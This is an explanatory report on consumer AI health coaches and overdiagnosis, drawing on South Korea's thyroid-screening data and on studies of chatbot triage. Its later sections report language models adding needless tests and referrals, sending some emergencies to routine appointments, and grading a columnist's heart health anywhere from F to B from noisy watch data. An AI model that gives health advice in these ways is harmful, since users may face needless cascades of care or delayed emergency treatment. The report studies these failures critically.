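# How AI health coaches should convey weak evidence and the risk of overdiagnosis

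## What AI health coaches do and how testing can harm healthy people

An AI health coach is a consumer product that interprets a person's own health data and advises on it, without a clinician in the conversation. Most are chatbots or phone apps that contain one. People ask them why their resting heart rate has risen, whether a cholesterol result matters, or what a line in a scan report means. Many of these people feel well, which makes it harder to give them good advice. Testing healthy people can catch a disease in time to cure it, but it can also find abnormalities that would never have mattered and lead to harmful treatment. Doctors learned this slowly, mostly from cancer screening, and the same harm can follow any test result in someone without symptoms.

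### The products and the data behind them

Watches, rings and wristbands record pulse, sleep and movement around the clock. Blood panels report dozens of substances at once, each alongside a reference range that covers the middle 95% of values in a healthy comparison group. A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the skin, tracks blood sugar through the day. Medical records add diagnoses, prescriptions and past results. Scan reports come with those records, or the user uploads them.

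The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explains in *Wearable Technologies* (2026) that a wearable in the United States counts as a medical device or a "wellness" device depending on what its maker intends it for. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices for safety and effectiveness but does not review wellness devices, even though both may track the same vital signs.

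ChatGPT has by far the largest audience. More than 300 million people a week bring it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), though that figure includes people who have not connected their records. In January 2026, Axios put the daily number above 40 million in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*. OpenAI first gave a limited group a separate space for health and found that more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. In July 2026 the company opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States, on free and paid plans, and let them use their connected data in any conversation. The data can come from Apple Health, hospital records, the clinic chain One Medical, or Function Health, which sells blood panels. ChatGPT can also send unprompted updates when a new record arrives or a new trend appears. OpenAI's help page,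 *Health in ChatGPT*, states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Google took its Health Coach out of preview in May 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini models and comes with a $9.99 monthly subscription. The coach combines fitness, sleep, nutrition and menstrual-cycle data with medical records for users in the United States. Kerns (2026) reported in *You'll soon be able to use Google Health* that Google and the device maker Abbott plan to add readings from Abbott's Lingo glucose sensor before the end of the year.

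In March 2025, Oura released Oura Advisor, the chatbot in the Oura Ring app. The company now has six million paid members. Oura says more than 60% of its beta testers returned to Advisor several times a week (Kollat, *Your Oura Ring just got a free upgrade*). Oura sells the ring with a notice that it is not a medical device.

WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, now sells members in the United States a panel of 65 blood markers that comes with an action plan and a clinician-reviewed report. Any member can upload results from elsewhere. WHOOP (2025) reported a waiting list of more than 350,000 when the panel launched. The company has since added medical records and video visits with clinicians (HLTH, *WHOOP Expands Digital Health Offering with HealthEx Integration and Clinician Video Visits*, 2026). Oura has agreed to buy Counsel Health, a service in which physicians supervise AI-based care.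 This may make coaches and clinics even harder to tell apart, but for now the everyday interpretation still happens in the chat.

### Screening, diagnosis and a patient who felt fine

A clinician making a diagnosis looks for the cause of a person's symptom, whereas screening means testing people who have no symptoms of the condition in question. The difference matters because serious disease is much more common among people with a suggestive symptom than among people without one. Someone who asks a coach about chest pain wants a diagnosis, but someone who lets software read a 65-marker panel or a year of heart-rate data is being screened for many conditions at once, perhaps without realizing it.

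Ruth, a hypothetical 47-year-old, feels well, but the app for her wearable rates her arteries as ten years older than she is, and she begins to worry about a stroke. Her doctor orders an ultrasound of her neck arteries, which are clear. The app's warning was a *false positive*, a result that signals a condition the person does not have.

The same scan shows a 7-millimetre lump in her thyroid, the gland at the front of the neck that regulates metabolism. The lump is an *incidental finding*, something unexpected that a test shows and that was not the reason for testing. A needle biopsy finds cancer cells, a surgeon removes the gland, and a pathologist confirms the cancer. Suppose that the tumour, left alone, would have stayed harmless until Ruth died of something else at 88. Her diagnosis is then an *overdiagnosis*, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused her symptoms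 or death. The app's warning has led to the scan, the biopsy, the operation and a daily hormone tablet. Such a series of further tests, referrals and treatments set off by one result is called a *cascade*.

A better test can correct a false positive, as the ultrasound did for Ruth's arteries, but it can't correct an overdiagnosis, because the earlier results were accurate. "Incidental" describes only how a finding was discovered, and some incidental findings are dangerous cancers that doctors catch in time. A cascade can also end well, depending largely on what people do with the information. In *Why More Medical Testing Doesn't Always Make Us Healthier*, the radiologist Davenport (2026) attributes most of the harm to the actions that follow a test rather than to the test itself.

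Ruth's cancer was harmless, but nobody will ever know that, because once the surgeon has removed it there is no way to learn what it would have done. Ruth is well, and she may tell her friends that her wearable saved her life. A woman whose tumour would have killed her without surgery would have the same scar and pathology report, and could tell the same story.

Researchers therefore look for overdiagnosis in populations. Pathologists have known from autopsies since the 1940s that thyroid cancer, a very rare cause of death, is common in people who died of other things. In an article that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted, the physician H. Gilbert Welch wrote that over a third of adults have such a cancer. Researchers also compare trends in diagnoses and deaths. If early detection catches cancers that would have killed, deaths should fall some years after testing spreads. If diagnoses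 climb steeply and deaths barely change, most of the additional patients probably had nothing that would have killed them. This inference is not certain, since a real rise in disease could coincide with better treatment and leave deaths flat, but sometimes the gap between the two trends is so large that this alternative is hard to defend.

### South Korea's thyroid cancers

The South Korean government began a national cancer-screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines, and many offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch described the episode in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014). In The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, Welch explained that the scan appealed to clinics because it was easy to sell, patients paid for it themselves,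 and the nodules it revealed brought in further paid work.

By 2014 nearly 19% of adults had had a thyroid check within the past two years, as Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. They also drew on national insurance and death records for everyone aged 20 or over:

| Year | New diagnoses | Diagnoses per 100,000 | Patients with lasting surgical complications | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
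|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 46.6 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 115.0 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 63.5 | 4,294 | 331 |

Diagnoses nearly tripled in six years and then fell by more than 40%, while deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year. The rise had begun long before 2006, and Ahn, Kim and Welch estimate that it was fifteenfold from 1993.

Nearly all the additional tumours were small. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients and found that tumours under 20 millimetres made up 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008. Median tumour size dropped from 18 to 8 millimetres. Among cancers found through symptoms, those of 30 millimetres or more did not increase. Some researchers had doubted that overdiagnosis could explain the worldwide rise, because large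 tumours had become more common in the United States along with small ones, but the Korean records give that doubt little support.

Park and colleagues concluded that a thyroid tumour can spread locally and still be indolent. About 62% of the increase consisted of tumours that had already reached neighbouring tissue or lymph nodes, but cancers that had spread to distant organs hardly increased. Even among tumours under 10 millimetres, more than a fifth had reached the lymph nodes.

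Kang and colleagues also tested the overdiagnosis explanation by comparing income groups. In 2012, the thyroid cancer diagnosis rate was 148 per 100,000 among the richest fifth of Koreans and 85 per 100,000 among the poorest fifth, but death rates were highest among the poorest. For lung cancer and stroke, where overdiagnosis is less likely, richer people had fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths. The income gap in thyroid cancer diagnoses therefore seems to reflect access to scanners more than differences in disease.

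The resulting treatment harmed some patients. Surgeons operated on about 93% of people newly diagnosed with thyroid cancer, performing some 40,000 operations in 2012 alone. Most patients who lose the whole gland need replacement hormone for life. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean operations in which 11% of patients developed hypoparathyroidism, a loss of the neighbouring glands' control over calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Park and colleagues cite figures that put the yearly economic burden of thyroid cancer in South Korea at $257 million in 2000 and $1.7 billion in 2010.

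In 2010 the Korean Thyroid Association advised against needle biopsy for most nodules under 5 millimetres. Diagnoses peaked in 2012, two years before a group of doctors publicly attacked thyroid screening and drew wide press coverage. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* that these doctors can at most have sped up a decline that had already begun, though many accounts credit them with it. The researchers think the new biopsy guidelines probably started the decline.

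Oh and colleagues also suggest that the scans may have caught some dangerous tumours early, because deaths per head had been falling since 2002 in men and 2004 in women, and cancers with distant spread since 2010. The fall in distant spread fits this explanation better than the fall in deaths, which began before most of the additional diagnoses. Screening may therefore have helped, but the benefit cannot have been large. By Kang and colleagues' figures, deaths fell from 1.0 per 100,000 adults in 2006–2010 to 0.8 in 2011–2015. If screening caused that whole decline, it saved roughly 75 lives a year, in a country where surgeons were operating on tens of thousands of people. No randomised trial has shown that thyroid screening works, according to the 2026 review *Beyond Overdiagnosis*.

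The additional diagnoses have not stopped entirely either. *Trust in Doctors, Health Care System Distrust, and Cancer Screening Among Koreans* (2026) notes in its introduction that thyroid cancer was still the country's most common cancer diagnosis in 2023.

### Why survival figures mislead

A testing company could truthfully report that 99% of the people whose cancer it found were alive five years later, even if the test had saved nobody. Survival rates are measured from diagnosis and include only people who have been diagnosed. Screening can raise them by finding cancers earlier and by finding some that would never have caused harm.

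*Lead-time bias* arises because survival is measured from diagnosis, and screening makes diagnosis earlier. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each has a cancer that will kill them at 70, whatever doctors do. Without screening, symptoms appear at 67 and everyone dies three years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 0%. With screening, doctors find the same cancers at 62 and everyone lives eight years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100%. All 100 people still die at 70, but they spend five more years as cancer patients.

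*Length bias* arises because a scan is more likely to catch slow-growing disease. Slow tumours spend longer in the body before they cause symptoms, so there are more of them to find on any given day. Suppose that 100 fast cancers and 100 slow ones become visible on a scan every year, and that the fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. If doctors wait for symptoms, they see equal numbers of each. If they scan everybody on one day, they find 100 fast cancers and 400 slow ones. Suppose also that, with or without the scan, 20% of people with fast cancers and 90% of people with slow ones are alive five years after symptoms would have begun. (Counting from symptoms removes the effect of lead time.) Survival is then 55% among people diagnosed from symptoms and 76% among people diagnosed by the scan, even though the scan did not help anyone live longer.

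Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which the tumour grows so slowly that it never causes symptoms. If 100 people have a cancer that kills 10 of them within five years, five-year survival is 90%. If testing also finds 900 people with harmless tumours, survival rises to 99%, although the same 10 people die. If testing then stopped finding the harmless tumours, survival would fall back to 90% and the cancer would seem to have become deadlier.

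Something like this may be happening in South Korea. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed 434,228 patients, grouped by year of diagnosis. Each year, thyroid cancer killed 1.94 per 1,000 patients in the 2005 group, 0.76 in the 2013 group and 2.70 in the 2018 group. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors have begun to overlook high-risk patients. Their concern deserves to be taken seriously, but the death rate roughly fell as diagnoses rose and rose as diagnoses fell, which is the pattern that dilution with harmless tumours would produce.

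Dilution cannot fully explain the rising death rate among patients, because the rate kept rising from 2015 to 2018 while the number of diagnoses held steady. Timing could explain part of the remaining rise. Follow-up ended in 2019, so the 2018 group was followed for only the first year or two, when people with very advanced cancer tend to die. Kim and colleagues also compared deaths within one year of diagnosis, which makes the groups more comparable. By that measure, patients from 2015–2018 looked much like those from 2005–2011, and only the peak years of 2012–2014 had notably low death rates. Deaths per head of the whole population kept falling into the late 2010s. Kim and colleagues had no data on tumour stage, so it remains possible that some aggressive cancers now go unnoticed for longer.

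Counting deaths in a whole population avoids both biases, because neither earlier diagnosis nor a larger pool of patients changes the count. A randomised trial is better still, because it compares deaths among everyone offered the test with deaths among everyone not offered it.

### The case for letting people test themselves

Consumer testing can still be useful. Scott and Thompson (2024) note in *Notification! You May Have Cancer* that routine screening finds fewer than 10% of cancers, and that most of the others are found only after a patient notices something and decides to see a doctor. People often miss symptoms such as fatigue and weight loss because they develop gradually, and often put off an appointment for fear of bothering the doctor. A sensor might detect a drop in activity before its wearer feels tired, and a hesitant person might feel justified in making an appointment after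 an alert. Scott and Thompson cite a study of shopping records in which purchases of painkillers and indigestion remedies rose eight months before a diagnosis of ovarian cancer.

The *base rate* of cancer, meaning how common it is among people like the one being tested, is very low. A test can therefore produce far more false alarms than it finds cancers, even if it has high *sensitivity* (it flags most people with the disease) and high *specificity* (it clears most people without it). A normal result may also lead someone with real symptoms to put off seeing a doctor.

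Access is a separate and probably stronger argument, because a person with no regular doctor may have no alternative to a coach. GAO expects wearables to help underserved people by extending remote monitoring, but warns that the devices vary in accuracy. Kerns reports that, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited by Abbott, more than 40% of American adults may meet the threshold for prediabetes and most of them do not know it. How much any one of them gains from finding out depends on *clinical utility*, the evidence that acting on a result improves people's health. Davenport is sceptical of whole-body scans for the general public, but thinks they are much more likely to help people with a genetic syndrome that causes cancer.

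People also have a claim to information about their own bodies, whether or not a trial has shown that having it lengthens life. One early user of Health in ChatGPT, a man with several overlapping conditions, told OpenAI that it made him feel "less lost in my own health history". On this view, the harm in South Korea came from the biopsies and operations, and the remedy is better advice after a test result rather than less information.

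Davenport objects that people find it very hard to know about a tumour and leave it alone. In 2014 the New York Times reported that few patients had taken up a New York hospital's offer to watch small thyroid cancers instead of removing them. Welch told The ASCO Post that this was understandable because waiting is always hard after a cancer diagnosis. But habits can change. Kim and colleagues found that 7.9% of Korean patients diagnosed in 2012 never had thyroid surgery, compared with 14.9% in 2018. Some of those patients may have been too ill for an operation. More than half of the patients who did have surgery kept part of the gland.

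## What current models advise by default

Better advice after a test result could prevent some needless treatment, but the AI models behind health coaches do not reliably give it. By default, they tend to recommend more tests, appointments and referrals than doctors do, yet they sometimes recommend waiting when a person needs urgent care. Most of the evidence comes from written cases that researchers gave to *large language models*, the software that runs chatbots. Few of those cases involve a healthy person with a wearable, so applying the results to health coaches requires some caution.

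### More tests and referrals than doctors order

In *NEJM AI*, Aran, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues (2026) compared treatment plans from 24 AI systems with those of the treating doctors, using 200 anonymised notes from US outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a plan based on how the patient had presented, and the researchers priced both plans at 2026 rates for Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. The AI plans averaged $314 per visit and the doctors' plans $97, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). Extra tests and specialist referrals contributed about equally to the gap. Commercial systems built for medicine were no more restrained than general-purpose chatbots.

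TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that average costs for the 20 general-purpose models ranged from $209 to $599 per visit, so even the cheapest model's plans cost more than twice as much as the doctors'. Much of the excess came from visits in which the doctor had ordered no tests, which made up 66.5% of all visits. Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits. The added tests were mostly complete blood counts, metabolic panels, and tests for thyroid-stimulating hormone, cholesterol and other blood fats, and haemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

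The researchers also prompted the models to be cost-conscious, or extremely unwilling to spend money. This made the plans cheaper, but they still cost more than the doctors' plans.

It is hard to tell how much of the extra care was wasteful. The doctors' plans record what they did, which was not always what they should have done, and nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included care that the doctor had omitted. The models also had only the notes, whereas a doctor who has examined a patient or seen last month's blood results may have a good, unrecorded reason to order nothing. The prices leave out any further tests and treatment that an added test might lead to, so they could understate the harm as easily as overstate it.

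Aran and colleagues conclude that the clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order, and that without a clinician, patients could receive all the excess care the models recommend. With an AI health coach, the user would have to recognise and decline an unnecessary blood panel.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one of these uncertainties by giving doctors and models the same text. The cases included Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients and exam questions. For each case, the yes-or-no questions were whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether to allocate a resource such as a blood test, a scan or a referral. The majority vote of three physicians counted as the correct answer. Most of the five models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the gap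 often grew when the researchers reworded a case.

Lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain this. GPT-4o matched the majority vote in 91.7% of its answers to the original cases, slightly more than the average physician (90.5%). The five models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5) and 2025 (DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma), so the exact error rates probably don't apply to the models people use today. However, newer models have also recommended too much care in other tests.

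### Too much care and too little from the same system

*Triage* means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. *Over-triage* is advising more urgent care than the case needs, and *under-triage* is advising less urgent care than it needs. ChatGPT Health made both errors in a single test.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases and gave each a correct answer: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. They gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. They ran the test in January 2026, within days of the launch, when ChatGPT Health used a version of GPT-5-mini.

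In the half of cases that had a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well at the middle levels of urgency. It was correct 93% of the time when the person needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the person needed one within two days. It did much worse at both extremes. When the person could have stayed home, it advised more care than needed in 83 of 128 responses (65%), usually a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. When the person needed emergency care, it advised waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

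The second figure drew wide press coverage, but it comes from four cases covering two conditions: an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health identified a blood reading as an early sign that breathing was failing, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

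OpenAI objected to the test's method. Its spokesperson told reporters that people use ChatGPT Health in conversation, where they can answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The test required a single letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered by running the basic version of all 60 cases through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts constant but varied whether the case used the original wording or a patient's own style, and whether the model answered with a letter or in prose. Two AI judges converted the prose answers into letters.

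| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The models' overall accuracy barely changed with format, but their failure rate on emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. All the prose "misses" in the patient's style were advice to see someone the same day, which the judges recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the person to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated this advice as safe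 and did not accept that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation rescues triage, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their evidence doesn't support this in general. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself or let any model continue a conversation past the first turn. Their results make 52% a poor estimate of how often a coach would miss an emergency. The results are less reassuring about the asthma case without measurements, which the models usually rated below an emergency in every format. Someone with worsening asthma who reads "be seen today" may wait until after work.

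The newer models still erred in both directions. When they were given the patient's wording and answered in prose, the judges rated about 12% of their advice as too urgent and about 10% as not urgent enough.

Later models have had lower error rates on narrower sets of questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 responses each from ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. The models differed much more in how often they underestimated urgency (under-triage) than in how often they overestimated it (over-triage). ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses and over-triaged in 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged in 13.3% and over-triaged in 7.3%. On the high-risk questions, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

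In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time. They generally recognised emergencies, but made more errors in distinguishing cases that needed a routine appointment from those that could be watched at home. These errors may matter more for a health coach, since most of its users are closer to that boundary than to an emergency. Half of the urology cases were emergencies, a far higher share than any coach would see.

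Tools already in use have similar problems. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. None of the studies it covers reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage. In one study, 60% of the users who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it, but this is weak evidence of what people would do because only ten assessments were too urgent.

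### Harm from what a model leaves out

Extra tests are common in these results, but a single omission can do far more harm than an unnecessary blood count. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured both kinds of harm. The study used 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with 4,249 possible recommendations in response. Specialists rated whether each recommended action would do more good than harm, and how serious it would be to take a wrong action or omit a right one.

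Of the 31 models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Choosing actions at random would have made them 63.9%, so the benchmark's design explains part of this share but not all of it.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that only offered reassurance. It would have caused severe harm in more than a quarter of cases, a higher rate than any of the models. A coach designed to prevent overdiagnosis by reassuring everyone would be much like this adviser. But the comparison exaggerates the danger for healthy users, because a doctor had already judged that each of the 100 cases needed a specialist's opinion. Reassurance is often the right answer for a healthy person who asks about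 a slightly odd reading.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues measured *completeness*, the share of cases in which a model recommended every highly appropriate action, and *restraint*, its tendency to stick to clearly appropriate actions rather than ones of uncertain value. Across single models and teams of models, those with more restraint tended to have lower completeness (a correlation of −0.69). OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of any single model and the lowest completeness. The safest systems had moderate restraint.

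Ten internists who answered a subset of the cases showed about as much restraint as the models did, which seems at odds with the threefold gap that Aran and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the internists, like the models, worked from text about a patient they had never met. But the physicians in Gourabathina and colleagues' study also worked from text, and they still recommended less unnecessary care than most of the models. The two studies differ in their cases, models and definitions of excess, and the available data don't show which difference matters.

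Models also leave out advice that involves no test. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a survey that 137 primary care physicians had answered in 2017. The models answered as 137 simulated physicians. The survey describes two middle-aged smokers with obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and asks which preventive services the physician would discuss in a long visit and which in a visit with five minutes to spare.

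The models ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83. They differed from the physicians mainly on diet, exercise and weight in the short visits, where the physicians had also disagreed with each other. About 38% of physicians were likely to raise these subjects, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. Physicians already give lifestyle advice less attention than its benefits justify, according to the analysis behind the original survey, and the models gave it even less.

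Avnat and colleagues also estimated how many years of life each recommendation would add. Models that recommended fewer services averaged more life-years per recommendation, and the relationship was strong in all four scenarios. This is partly arithmetic, because picking only the best few options raises the average even if the total benefit falls. The result still matters for a coach, whose users will act on only so many suggestions. The study can't reveal overtesting, because the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends every service on the list. The models also had instructions to follow the May 2017 guidelines.

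### Different advice from the same facts

An average error rate can hide large differences between one answer and the next. Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, a Washington Post columnist connected it to the 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements his Apple Watch had recorded over ten years. He described what happened in a column that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

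He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. When he questioned the grade, it apologised, called the result a blunt reading of device data alone, and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question several times, the grade ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave him a C, and its grades ranged from C to B− when he asked again.

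His own doctor said the F was wrong. The doctor thought his risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably would not pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless". ChatGPT had his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but based much of its judgement on two weaker measures. One was VO2 max, or peak oxygen use during exercise, which a watch only estimates. The other was heart-rate variability, a noisy measure of how much the gaps between beats vary. His resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, but ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear signal about his health. In some conversations it lost track of his age and gender or ignored his recent blood tests.

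The man's doctor ordered a blood test for a closer look at his heart. It included lipoprotein(a), a particle that raises the risk of heart disease. This was the one test the doctor thought worth adding, and neither chatbot had suggested it. ChatGPT had also alarmed the man even though his risk was low.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings. It said ChatGPT may weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said some variation is inherent in chatbots. Both companies said their products do not provide clinical assessments, but the columnist pointed out that the chatbots could have declined to grade him, as they did when he asked at what age he might die.

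This is one man's experience with an early release, and asking for a letter grade may produce more erratic answers than an open question would. Still, the error is clear without expert review, because his heart had not changed between questions and F and B could not both have been right.

Wording can also change the advice, so an anxious user and a calm one could be told different things about the same ache. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote patients' messages in a more colourful tone, mostly by adding a word such as "really" or "very", and in an uncertain tone, with phrases such as "I think" or "maybe". The colourful versions cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by about 16. In cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5 lost 13, averaged over changes of tone and gender. Physicians' own accuracy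 hardly changed in these cases, but selecting them this way nearly guarantees that. The models often shifted towards more unnecessary care, though under some rewrites Qwen2.5 also missed more of the care that patients needed.

Other people's opinions had a smaller effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks to prompts, such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its triage level in 13.3% of responses when the prompt included such a remark and in 3.3% when it didn't. Nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable.

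### Why models recommend too much or too little

Researchers have proposed several causes and have tested missing context most directly. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote two versions of each case, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results. In cases where the patient could have stayed at home, over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4% when the findings were included. One case described a 24-year-old man who had had a sore throat for three days. ChatGPT Health sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16 responses when it had only his symptoms, but told him to stay at home every time when it also had a negative strep test and a normal white cell count.

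More context therefore reduces needless appointments, but here that context came from testing the man's throat and blood. A coach without a user's test results may give more urgent advice than one that has them, and may tell the user to get tested.

Extra findings did not reduce ChatGPT Health's under-triage of emergencies. The rate was 46.9% without them and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, which answered patient-style messages in prose, under-triage fell from about 14% without objective data to 5% with it, but over-triage fell only from 13% to 11%. Missing context contributes to both errors, but how much it contributes to each seems to depend on the model and the cases.

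Another proposed cause is that models don't bear the cost of extra tests. Aran and colleagues partly tested this with cost-conscious prompts, which reduced the excess but left a large gap. The lack of a cost constraint therefore probably explains some of the excess, but it can't explain all of it unless the models followed the instruction badly. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator shows that a system can be economical. Medical Economics reports that the system, working within an $8,000 budget on 56 difficult cases, reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and at 19.1% lower cost per case. However, that comparison is with physicians, not with the same system working without a budget.

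Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. Developers train models to be broadly helpful and harmless, and evaluate medical models mostly on factual questions, so neither teaches a model to weigh the benefit of a test against its burden. This is conjecture, because the researchers did not compare models with different training.

*MedAction* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It describes a model that learned step-by-step diagnosis through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. On 100 hard cases, the model ordered about $1,011 worth of tests per case, compared with $841 for the model it started from, and its diagnostic accuracy rose from 46% to 70%. It spent less than the original model at each early stage but continued investigating for longer. It was also 13% cheaper and more accurate than OpenAI's o3-mini. Training for diagnosis can evidently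 increase testing. The extra tests here accompanied many more correct answers, but all of these patients had a disease to find, and testing for as long might harm a healthy person.

More capable models are not consistently more or less restrained in their advice. Wu and colleagues found slightly more restraint in larger models and in those that reason at length before answering. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that two Claude models over-triaged more often when they used extended reasoning under a detailed triage prompt. That result came from a single run, and the researchers present it only as a hypothesis.

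The last proposed cause is fear of missing something. Aran and colleagues compare the AI plans to *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Nobody can sue a model, so any defensiveness would have to come from the legal caution of the company that trains it or the habits of the doctors whose writing it learned from. None of these studies tests either explanation. In Avnat and colleagues' survey, models' priorities closely matched physicians', which fits the idea that models imitate doctors, but imitation alone would not make their plans three times as expensive.

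Fear of omission also does not explain why ChatGPT Health told people with emergencies to wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the model tended towards the middle of the triage scale, perhaps because very mild and very severe cases are scarce in its training data. This would lead it to over-triage mild cases and under-triage severe ones, as they observed. They did not examine the training data, and their explanation does not account for why other models add blood tests to visits where the doctor ordered none.

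## Judging whether a measurement means anything

Some bad advice starts with a number too unreliable to interpret. When ChatGPT gave a columnist's heart health an F, it relied largely on two such numbers from his watch. Language models make this problem worse because they can write a convincing explanation for almost any figure. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes a runner whose tracker put his heart-rate variability at 60, which gave him "more stress than clarity" until he began asking Claude what his data meant for his training. An engineer in the same article gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was stressing him, and Claude named a "prime suspect". Either answer could be right, but sounding convincing doesn't show that the data can support it.

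### Three questions in order

Before interpreting a number, a coach should ask whether the device or laboratory test is accurate (*analytical validity*), whether the value tracks or predicts a person's health (*clinical validity*), and whether acting on it improves health (*clinical utility*). *Predictive Biomarkers for Asymptomatic Adults* (Wiedermann, Engl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only a minority of the markers now offered to people without symptoms meet all three criteria.

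The answer can be yes to one question and no to the next. Laboratories can read the APOE gene, and one version of it is the strongest genetic risk factor for late-onset Alzheimer's disease. But many carriers of that version never develop the disease, many non-carriers do, and the lifestyle advice is the same for both. Wiedermann and colleagues note that guidelines therefore discourage APOE testing in general practice. The result does help doctors plan treatment with certain Alzheimer's drugs, so a test's utility also depends on the decision it informs.

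Clinical utility is hardest to show, because improving a number may not improve the health outcome it is usually associated with. In Science News' *Measure blood sugar with a grain of salt*, the epidemiologist Nicole Spartano describes wearing a glucose sensor while eating rice. Her glucose stayed flat when she ate quickly and spiked when she chewed slowly. Judging by glucose alone, she might have decided to eat faster, but eating fast encourages overeating.

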